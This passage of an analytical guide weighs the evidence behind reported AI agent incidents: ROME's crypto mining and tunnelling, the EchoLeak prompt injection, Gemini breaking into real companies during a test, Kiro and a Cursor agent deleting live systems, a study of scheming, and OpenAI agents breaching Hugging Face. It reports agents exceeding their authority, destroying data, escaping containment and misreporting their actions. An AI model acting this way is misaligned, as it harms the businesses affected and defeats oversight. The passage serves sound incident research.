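Under the rule for admissions, the security violations and the mining can count as confirmed, because the team had to concede that its own safeguards had failed and that the mining created "legal and reputational exposure". But an employee or a hacker mining on the company's servers would probably have been more embarrassing than an unexpectedly resourceful agent, and attributing the mining to the agent also helps justify the new safety data the team describes. The claims that the agent caused the mining and acted without instruction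 therefore remain alleged.

### Other explanations for the same logs

The matching timestamps are good evidence that the traffic came from the agent's sessions. They don't show whether the agent set out to mine cryptocurrency or ran somebody else's mining program without recognising it.

The team built its training tasks partly from public code in more than 20,000 repositories. Criminals sometimes hide mining programs in public software packages. If the agent had installed such a package while fixing a bug, the firewall would have reported mining traffic at that moment, and the log would have shown the agent starting the step that led to it. A text file in a repository could also have contained instructions to open a tunnel, in which case the agent would have been following an instruction that wasn't in the team's own prompt.

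The team knew about these routes. When it later built security tests for its model, it planted malicious files and vulnerable dependencies in code repositories. But the team doesn't mention searching for either in its account of the original incident.

The agent's exact commands would help to settle the question. If the agent downloaded a mining program by name, that would support the team's explanation. If it installed an ordinary-looking package, investigators would need to search that package. The team could also release the tasks, because each came with instructions for rebuilding its software environment. Testing the published version of ROME would be less useful. After the incident, the team created examples of safe behaviour for later training, so the published model may now behave differently.

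### What the press added to the ROME report

Some articles gave the agent a motive. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The team called the behaviour "instrumental side effects", which suggests both a step towards a goal and an accident, and gave no evidence of what the agent was trying to achieve. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that powerful AI systems would seek similar things whatever their final aims. The case could be an example only if the agent mined on purpose.

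Other articles misreported the evidence. The team ruled out only prompts that asked for mining or tunnelling, but Heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team ruled out prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and any other manipulation. A reader of Heise would therefore think the team had eliminated one of the main alternative explanations.

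Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* states that the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage". The behaviour did occur during training, but the team wrote that its first warning came from the firewall, not from "training curves", the graphs that track a model's progress.

Semafor understated the incident by writing that the agent attempted to mine, when the team reported actual mining. The Axios headline that the agent "freed itself" is an overstatement, because it suggests that the agent left Alibaba's servers, while the team described only a connection to an outside address.

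The OECD's monitor made a stranger error in *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). Its explanation of why the event counts as an incident or hazard begins with a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, which has nothing to do with ROME. The Axios article mentions a wrongful-death suit over Google's Gemini as background, so the OECD's software probably drew its explanation from that article or a similar one.

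### EchoLeak and the term "real-world"

In its subtitle, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in a "production" system. Both terms describe the target accurately, but neither means that a criminal had used the attack, so Kumar and colleagues list it as demonstrated.

The evidence that the weakness existed is strong. Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it and publicly acknowledged it. Reddy and Gujral credit Aim's researchers with the exploit, so their paper is a secondary source for the discovery. Microsoft's acknowledgement is especially useful because outsiders can no longer repeat the attack on the corrected product, and because the company was admitting a flaw in its own software. Peer review could add little to that evidence.

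The evidence that nobody suffered harm is weaker. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had fixed the problem before it affected customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure also ruled out use by real attackers. Microsoft may well be right, but it had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, so "no documented harm" is a safer description than "no harm". The severity score of 9.3 that Aim reported to SC Media doesn't help to settle whether anyone was harmed, because such scores only measure how dangerous a flaw is.

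Later research can lose this distinction. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a preprint about AI agents with memory, describes EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". This description presents a demonstration as a large data theft, names no victim and contradicts Microsoft's account. It may come from a misreading of phrases such as "real-world exploit". Although the preprint looks like a research source, an editor who cited it as evidence of harm would be relying on a retelling.

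Of the 285 records in the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) that began as research demonstrations or as flaws reported to a vendor, only five involve realized harm. An editor should therefore assume that a new demonstration has not yet caused harm unless a source identifies someone it affected.

### What a count measures

AIR counts events that other people reported. Kumar and colleagues warn that its percentages describe the events they collected and can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents fail.

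A single productive researcher can make agents look less harmful by publishing more demonstrations. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and none of the 75 involves realized harm. In the paper's own checks, excluding that website raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

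Similarly, much of the difference in recorded harm between fully autonomous systems and assistants reflects how people found the events. Realized harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants, but this does not show that autonomy makes agents several times more harmful. Of the 83 assistant records, 76 began as demonstrations or reports to vendors, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. Among failures that happened without an attacker, harm followed in all four assistant cases and in 13 of the 16 fully autonomous ones.

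A reviewer can catch mistakes in this kind of reasoning without witnessing any of the incidents. Kumar and colleagues released their records and code with the paper, so a reviewer can redo the calculations.

### The ransomware paper

One count that failed such checks appeared in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from the Sloan School of Management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. In such attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors worked at or were affiliated with MIT, and the other two worked for the security vendor Safe Security.

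The body of the paper attributes 80.83% of the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". The executive summary says AI "drives" 80% of attacks, and the subtitle calls them "AI-Driven". These claims are very different, because a gang might use a chatbot to polish one ransom note and carry out every other attack without it.

Siegel and colleagues counted 2,272 AI attacks, which is exactly the total for the eight groups in their table. They therefore counted every attack by those groups as an AI attack. The calculation they needed was:

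*share of attacks using AI = sum over all groups of (attacks by the group × fraction of them using AI) ÷ all attacks*

They in effect assumed that AI played a part in all of the eight groups' attacks and in none of anyone else's. If AI had played a part in 5% of the eight groups' attacks and in none of the others, the result would have been 4%. If each group had used it in only one attack, the result would have been about 0.3%. Their data can't distinguish between these possibilities, even if all eight groups used AI in some way.

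The evidence for that assumption was also poor. For four of the groups, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (75%), the table's footnotes cite advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the footnote cites a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, which can't show what the group did in 2023 and 2024. The source on FunkSec does describe the group as powered by AI, but FunkSec carried out only 74 attacks, about 3% of the total.

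Other errors were visible in the text. The paper describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both were self-spreading programs from 2017 that exploited flaws in Windows and did not use AI. It credits one group with 155 attacks and another with 189, then reverses the two figures in a table on the same page.

### Objections and withdrawal

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont led the criticism, arguing that the paper labelled almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence and treated Emotet, a malicious program that had disappeared years earlier, as AI-driven. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, ridiculed the method. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics also complained that the authors had not explained how they determined that an attack involved AI.

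MIT Sloan then removed the paper. It had also promoted the figure in a blog post originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Techzine reports that the school gave the post a more neutral title.

The objections show that the 80% figure lacked adequate support, but they don't establish the true share. Beaumont, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He pointed to data from companies that respond to attacks, showing that intruders mostly get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched equipment. This is useful evidence from someone who works in the field, but it is less informative about whether attackers used AI to write a program or a message than about how they entered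 a network. The source on FunkSec suggests that at least one group did use AI for such writing.

Peer review could have helped here, because the faults were in the definitions, the arithmetic and the citations. A reviewer could have found the main problem in an afternoon by opening four footnotes. Reviewers would have had no comparable way to check what the ROME team saw on its servers.

### An institution's name as a substitute for evidence

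MIT's name probably helped the figure spread. On 11 September, Sivesind (2025) described the work in *When Ransomware Meets AI* as a joint study from MIT Sloan and Safe Security, and assured readers that the statistic was "based on comprehensive, real-world data". The data covered real attacks but did not show which of them had used AI.

A university's name on a working paper usually means that someone who works there wrote it, but the university has not necessarily checked the results. The name can reasonably affect how much a reader trusts the paper at first, since researchers at a respected institution have a reputation to lose and may be more careful on average. But the reader should not give the name more weight after reading the footnotes, which are much better evidence about this particular paper.

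The same caution applies to critics' reputations. Beaumont and Hutchins know the field well, but someone who rejected the figure only because they rejected it would be choosing one reputation over another. Gooding's point about the CISA advisories is more persuasive because anyone can check it by searching the advisories for mentions of AI.

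## When a third-party report is credible

A third-party report is an account from someone other than the developer, such as a victim, a user, a security firm, a regulator or a journalist. Most third parties have no stake in the AI product's reputation, so their accounts can serve as a check on the developer's. But they often can't see what the AI did, and many have interests of their own. A famous name, such as MIT's on the ransomware paper, is a poor guide to which accounts to believe.

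### Four tests

A source is credible to the extent that its claims should change a reader's mind before anyone produces a log or document that others can check. Four tests help readers judge a source's credibility.

The most important factor in a third-party report's credibility is the source's access to the facts. The source may have seen the event, the logs or the damage, or spoken to someone who did. Even an honest source without access can only repeat what others said. Access has to be judged separately for each claim.

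The next test is how often the source's earlier claims of the same kind held up, and whether it corrected the ones that didn't. A newspaper that is reliable about company mergers, for example, may have no record on malicious software.

A credible source also makes specific claims that could be proved wrong. The claim that an agent interrupted a named service for 13 hours in mid-December is, if false, much easier to refute than the claim that AI agents are causing trouble at large companies, so a source that values its reputation will hesitate to make it without good grounds. Specific details count for much less when nobody can check them, because an invented story can be detailed too.

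The last test is what the source could gain from the claim, such as money, legal advantage, publicity or a chance to blame someone else. A claim that hurts the person making it deserves more weight, for the same reason a developer's admission does.

Adding up the four results would be a mistake, because each affects credibility differently. Poor access limits what a source can establish, even if the source has a good record. A strong interest in the outcome matters less when the claims are easy to check. For example, a customer who is suing a software company has a strong reason to exaggerate, but if she publishes the complete session log, readers can judge the log instead of relying on her account.

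| Source | Access to the facts | Record of accuracy | Specific claims | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Direct for the loss, often none for the AI's part | Usually none, because most people are victims only once | Often precise about losses | Compensation, sympathy, or shifting blame |
| User | Sees the session, but not the developer's logs | Usually unknown | Ranges from a full transcript to a cropped screenshot | Attention, a refund, or hiding a careless instruction |
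| Security firm | Holds the malicious files or the victim's network data | Public, so anyone can look it up | Often very precise | Sells protection and gains from being first |
| Regulator | Can demand documents and testimony | Usually good | Precise in final findings, vague in early announcements | May want to look active, or to avoid blame for acting late |
| Journalist with unnamed sources | Indirect, through people who may have seen the event | The outlet's past stories and corrections | Varies with the sources | Wants an exclusive, and the sources may have grievances |

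Regulators come closest to passing all four tests, but only once they have finished investigating. Wang and colleagues mention that the Australian government opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. That shows officials took the matter seriously, but it doesn't establish why the agent entered the portals or what instructions it had.

Reports based on unnamed sources are the hardest to judge, because only the journalist knows who the sources are. A careful journalist gives readers some help by stating how many people spoke, how they know what they claim, whether the journalist saw any documents, and how the company responded.

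### The Gemini break-ins

On 18 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that one of Google's Gemini models had broken into the systems of three companies in May. The model was taking a hacking test run by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the three incidents the same day.

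The test was a "capture the flag" exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The Journal reports that the fictional company had the same name as a real one. The model guessed passwords until it got into one protected system. In the other two cases, it found credentials in public repositories. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* adds that the model found these repositories by searching the web for the company's name, and that the credentials belonged to other companies.

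The Journal's story is more credible because it gave specific details that Google could have denied, including a month, a number of victims and the name of the testing firm. Google also confirmed the incidents, evidently with reluctance, since it had not disclosed them until the newspaper asked.

However, Google confirmed less than the Journal reported. The Reuters story *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) separates the statement by Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, from the details Reuters took from the Journal.

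| Detail | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A Gemini model entered three real companies' systems in May, during Irregular's test | Google's confirmation |
| The model used public information and guessed credentials, and took the sites for part of the test | Google's statement |
| Google made sure that the three companies knew | Google's statement |
| Irregular told the affected AI developers in late July | Irregular's statement to the press |
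| The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from public repositories in two | The Journal (Google's statement mentions both methods in general terms) |
| The fictional company shared its name with a real one | The Journal |
| Irregular had left internet access open by mistake | Irregular's comments to the Journal |
| The model stopped each time it realised that a system was real | Google's word, without published logs |

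Some of the details sourced to the Journal may also come from Google. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report, attributes the shared name to Google. If that is right, the Journal was relaying Google's admission, and the detail is nearly confirmed.

The claim that the model stopped should count as alleged, even though Google made it on the record. Google used it to argue that the model had "acted appropriately", and defended not disclosing the incidents by saying they had caused no harm. It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Google has not named the three companies, so outsiders cannot ask them when the intrusions ended or what the model touched. Sabin nevertheless states, without attributing the claim to Google, that the model stopped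 as soon as it realised its mistake.

The answer also affects how the incident compares with others. According to Anews, the Journal reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 continued after suspecting it had reached a real company, whereas OpenAI's model believed its target was part of the simulation. By that account, Gemini behaved best of the three, but outsiders would need all three sets of logs to confirm the ranking. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, rejected Google's description. He told the Journal that models were going out of bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks", which is true of Gemini whether or not it stopped afterwards.

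### What a partial confirmation is worth

When a company confirms part of a story, the rest becomes more credible, because the newspaper's sources have proved to be well informed. The size of the effect depends on how many details were open to refutation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good sources get 95% of such details right and poor ones get 60% right, and that a reader first thinks the two kinds equally likely. Google then confirms three details: the month, the number of companies and the testing firm. The odds that the sources are good become:

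*1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.60)³ ≈ 4.0, or a probability of about 80%*

The chance that the next detail is right rises from about 78% to 88%, a useful gain that still leaves roughly one unconfirmed detail in eight wrong. The gain would be smaller if Google itself had supplied some of the three details, because those details don't test the newspaper's other sources.

Retellings of this story contained errors that a reader of the Reuters version could have spotted. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* extends the shared name to all three cases. The Hindustan Times headline calls the victims AI companies, although the article never does. Senjo (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, dropped two words that limited the original claim to the first known breakout by *Google's* AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed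 similar breakouts.

Irregular was also involved in those earlier incidents, and its spokesperson said that the Gemini case involved the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore argues that the news is mainly about one supplier's faulty test environment, not about four developers losing control of four models. She is right about the open internet connection, and treating the four disclosures as independent evidence of how easily models escape would be overcounting. But the connection only made the break-ins possible. The model itself guessed a password, and the different accounts of when each model stopped suggest that the models' behaviour mattered too.

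Irregular's explanation also suits the company fairly well, because a single problem, already fixed, is less damaging to a testing firm than several. Its admission that the problem was in its own tests is credible, but its assurance that it has resolved "all known issues" is as hard to check as any developer's claim to have fixed a problem.

### Amazon, Kiro and the Financial Times

Google accepted the newspaper's story about its AI. Amazon, by contrast, published a rebuttal, although it had conceded much of what the newspaper reported.

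*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), published in the Financial Times on 20 February, reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had suffered at least two outages because of errors involving its own AI tools. In mid-December, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to explore the costs of AWS services, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Four people familiar with the matter said that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the AI work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

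Amazon had already given the newspaper its account of the outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

Amazon then took the unusual step of issuing a rebuttal, which GeekWire dates to the same Friday afternoon. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

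Set side by side, the two accounts overlap a good deal.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer was interrupted in December | Reported | Agreed | Confirmed |
| Engineers were using Kiro | Reported | Conceded, as a "coincidence" | Confirmed |
| The employee's permissions were too broad | Reported as Amazon's reply | Asserted | Alleged, but uncontested |
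| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Four unnamed people | Not addressed in the rebuttal | Alleged |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | Reported | "Brief", with no duration given | Alleged |
| The AI caused the interruption | Reported | Denied | Disputed |
| AI tools were behind a second outage | One employee and others | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS | Disputed |

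Amazon's denial of a second event could mean that nothing happened, or that something happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. The two sides agree that an agent was at work in the December event and that a service went down. They disagree about which of the conditions that led to the outage should be called its cause.

### Two causes of one outage

Amazon argues that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That is surely true, but AIID's but-for test depends on what *would* probably have happened without the AI, not what could have. If the four people described Kiro's action correctly, changing one condition at a time shows the difference.

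| Permissions | Who makes the change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Kiro | The outage that happened |
| Correctly limited | Kiro | No outage, because Kiro can't delete the environment unaided |
| Too broad | An engineer, by hand | No outage, unless the engineer also decides to delete the environment |

The middle row supports Amazon, since proper permissions would have prevented the outage. The last row supports the newspaper, because an engineer fixing a routine problem would probably not have deleted a system that customers were using. Engineers do sometimes make such mistakes, but if an engineer would not have made this one, the excessive permissions and the agent's choice were both necessary causes of the outage.

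Each side then picked the cause that suited it. Amazon was encouraging its engineers to use AI coding tools, and it could correct a misconfigured role without casting doubt on those tools. The newspaper's headline that a bot "took down Amazon Web Services" greatly exaggerated an interruption to one cost-reporting tool in one region. An AIID editor could avoid favoring either account by stating the interruption and Kiro's involvement as fact and attributing the deletion to the Financial Times. The event would probably qualify for the database because an AI agent reportedly used the faulty access.

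The newspaper's sources look fairly good on the four tests. They seem to have had access, their claims were specific, and Amazon's own comments confirmed the basic outline. It is less clear that the four were independent of one another. Amazon had posted an internal postmortem of the outage, and if all four had only read it, their accounts came from one document. Amazon could settle most of the dispute by publishing the postmortem, which should record what Kiro did, what the engineer had approved and how long the service was down.

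Amazon and the Financial Times clashed again in March, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026), a sardonic account by a long-time observer of AWS, reports that Amazon published a second rebuttal on 11 March. In that post, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its first assertions.

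Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents, which both CNBC and the Financial Times had seen, originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting at which staff were to discuss it. The deletion may have removed an embarrassing truth or corrected a careless guess, but the first draft still shows what at least one employee believed before the company had to answer questions in public. Because two newsrooms saw the documents, we can be more confident about their contents than if one had seen them and a dozen others had rewritten its story. This doesn't help establish whether the draft was right.

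### PromptLock

Security firms often have better access to evidence than journalists because they can take a malicious program apart. On 26 August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Its researchers had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The program used an openly available OpenAI language model to write malicious scripts as it ran. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in real attacks and that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work.

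About a week later, ESET updated its announcement. Researchers at New York University had contacted the company, and their academic prototype closely resembled the samples. The university explained that the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during testing. ESET maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET had the files, so it could establish what the program did, and nothing in the update contradicts those findings. It couldn't tell from a file on VirusTotal who wrote the program or why, so it had to infer both. Its inferences were good, but the phrase "first AI-powered ransomware" still led many people to imagine a criminal gang. ESET had an interest in announcing a first, and a few more days of enquiries might have turned up the university team.

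ESET published the correction itself, which should slightly raise its standing on the second test. The technical detail in its announcement also helped, because the New York team could recognise its own work from the description. A vaguer announcement might have gone uncorrected for much longer. In an incident database, PromptLock belongs among the demonstrated capabilities, because AI involvement is confirmed, no victim is known, and researchers designed the attack.

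### The agent that "wrote an apology"

Users are often the first to report that an agent has misbehaved. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted his company's database in nine seconds, along with the backups. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Farrant reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours, during which rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records.

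Crane is a good source on the loss. He ran the company, he gave specific figures, and his customers would have noticed at once if the service had been working. But his first account was too pessimistic. He wrote that three months of reservations were "gone", but two days after the incident he confirmed that the company had recovered the data. Anyone relying only on his first post would record a temporary outage as a permanent loss.

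His account of the cause deserves more caution. Crane said that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", and he blamed "systemic failures" across an industry that connects agents to live systems before making them safe. He may be right, but he also had an interest in blaming the industry rather than PocketOS, because his customers had reason to ask why an agent doing a routine task could reach the live database and its backups. Amazon had a similar interest when it pointed to access controls rather than the AI.

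The most quoted evidence is the agent's own explanation. When questioned, it replied that Crane had "never asked me to delete anything" and that it had decided by itself to delete the database to "fix" a credential mismatch. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane called this a written confession. Farrant's headline calls it an apology, although the quoted passage admits fault without apologising.

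### Why a confession from an agent is weak evidence

A human confession is persuasive mainly because the person may lose a job or go to prison for it. People therefore seldom confess to things they didn't do, although it happens under pressure. An agent has no comparable reason to hold back. It generates a reply that fits the conversation so far, and if that includes a deleted database and an angry user, a contrite explanation fits well. It might produce much the same reply even if the deletion had resulted from an ambiguous instruction or a badly labelled database.

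The reply can still be accurate, because the session's earlier commands are normally part of the text the model is working from. But then the commands are the evidence, and the confession is a secondary source. Its account of motive is weaker still, because the statement that it decided to act by itself is an explanation written after the event, and nothing in the published exchange shows that it matches whatever process produced the command.

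Wang and colleagues faced a related problem when they rebuilt reported incidents and ran current models through them. Agents misreport their actions, and the paper gives the example of the agent that deleted a live database on Replit. The researchers therefore used ordinary code to inspect the files and databases after each session and determine whether harm had occurred.

An agent's final message may give little reassurance even when it mentions no damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user sees a 50% chance that an agent has damaged something. Suppose also that agents leave the damage out of their final message in half of all harmful sessions, and never report damage in harmless ones. If the final message mentions no damage, the likelihood ratio for harm is 0.5, and the probability of harm falls only from 50% to 33%. That is still a considerable risk for a user who stops checking.

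An agent's confession is most useful as a lead. The PocketOS agent mentioned a credential mismatch, which an investigator could look for in the configuration. The record of commands would show which credentials the agent used and whether an approval request came before the deletion. The full set of prompts would show whether Crane or a colleague had written something the agent could have read as permission. Until somebody publishes that material, Crane's account of his own company confirms the loss, but the claim that the agent acted without instruction remains an allegation.

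### Collecting users' posts on a large scale

One way to address the weakness of single accounts is to gather many of them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collects accounts of scheming by AI. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the AI's developers or users want. Laboratory tests had produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the tests were artificial, so the study looked for examples in ordinary use.

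The researchers searched X for posts that combined terms for AI systems with terms for scheming. They kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, because a transcript shows more than a description does. After a pre-screening step, they scored the remaining reports on a nine-point scale, kept those with a score of at least five, and merged reports of the same event. They found 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, or roughly one for every 263 transcripts.

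The study's 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a wider category than scheming. It includes behaviour that is misaligned but open, or covert but not misaligned. An agent that openly took one action against its user's wishes could qualify, so the study is not evidence that 698 AI systems plotted in secret.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe transcripts as highly reliable evidence of real interactions, but the two kinds they used, share links and screenshots, deserve different levels of trust. They argue that nobody can doctor a share link, because the page comes from the chatbot company. A share link also shows more of the conversation. A screenshot can capture agents working outside a chat window, which a share link can't, but anyone can edit or crop it. Even a screenshot shared in good faith may leave out an earlier instruction that told the agent to behave as it did. A share link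 might also not display the user's custom settings, which can influence the model's behavior from the start of the conversation.

A high score therefore means that the posted material looks like clear evidence, not that anyone examined the user's machine, obtained the developer's logs or confirmed that the files in the story had disappeared. The team also removed usernames before reviewing the posts, which protected people's privacy but prevented reviewers from considering a poster's reputation.

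How much this matters depends on the conclusion. One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, and the team's manual review of individual incidents can supply one. But the study's best-known result is a trend, which depends on all the cases. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

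If the share of false or misleading reports stayed constant, the trend would survive, because the errors would cancel out. If the share changed, the true growth would be:

*true growth = 4.9 × (share genuine in the last month ÷ share genuine in the first month)*

If 90% of the reports were genuine at the start but only 60% at the end, because dramatic screenshots had become a good way to attract attention, genuine reports would have grown about 3.3-fold, still a large increase. The comparison with posts about scheming also doesn't adjust for the number of people using agents. If three times as many people used agents in March as in October, incidents would have tripled with no change in how the agents behaved.

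The study finds events that news-based databases would probably miss, since few newspapers will report that a coding agent lied about a test. Its 698 incidents are best treated as allegations with supporting evidence, some of it very good. Before adding one to a database, an editor would still have to open the share link, ask the user for the whole session, and check whether anything outside the conversation had changed.

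## Independent investigation and replication

Developer admissions, customer posts and stories from unnamed sources all require readers to trust someone's account. An outsider can check the account against the original evidence, or researchers can recreate the situation to see whether the harm recurs. An investigation can establish what happened in a particular event only if whoever holds the logs cooperates. Researchers can attempt a replication without anyone's cooperation, but the result shows only what happens in the recreated situation.

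### Two inquiries into one attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its live systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system ran the whole attack, reached some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but did not know which model was behind them. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions.

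On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and had tried to cut them off from the internet. Hugging Face had reported the attack five days earlier without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

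OpenAI explained in a technical report the following month how it had reached this conclusion. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, but nobody yet connected it with the break-in. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own inquiry had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

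The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records is the best evidence in the case. Each company had collected its records separately, before either knew of a connection, and two unrelated break-ins would be very unlikely to share stolen credentials, a storage account and a server name. The attribution was also an admission against OpenAI's interests, and Hugging Face accepted it.

OpenAI said in its first statement, in July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the technical report, an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, had already led staff to agents in the same test that were using an internal store of software packages as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, so OpenAI took it offline, and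 cyber tests resumed two days later. The July statement wasn't false, but it omitted these earlier warnings.

The technical report appeared on 26 August with a shorter statement, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says that an internal research model had mainly driven the attack. On the same day METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published the results of a joint outside investigation. Redwood's website carries the same text, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation therefore counts as one source, although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to reports by independent firms.

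### What METR and Redwood could see

Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI agreed to all of their access and could have refused it. Wijk and colleagues describe the terms in enough detail to show what they could and couldn't check.

| Subject | What OpenAI provided | What they could not see or control |
|---|---|---|
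| Messages between agents | 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which made up over 70,000 messages and files | A small share of messages sent through other channels |
| Actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought | Slightly under 10% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with free use worth about $400,000 | The internal research model, which OpenAI had locked away |
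| Staff and systems | Conversations with nine researchers, and further data on request | OpenAI's systems, which they could not search themselves |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of the work | OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

Ezell and colleagues say that investigators of an agent incident need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. METR and Redwood had most of the logs and could ask staff about the tools. But they could not run the model that did most of the damage, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way under different instructions.

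The extra visits improved the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, for which it selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. Until then, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a project. It was an agent's name, usually that of the agent that coordinated much of the cheating. If the investigation had ended after two days, the published report would probably have contained this mistake.

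To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. The check is sensible, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check would reveal an accidental gap more easily than a deliberate omission. Still, it would be extremely hard to invent more than a thousand very long transcripts that match tens of thousands of messages.

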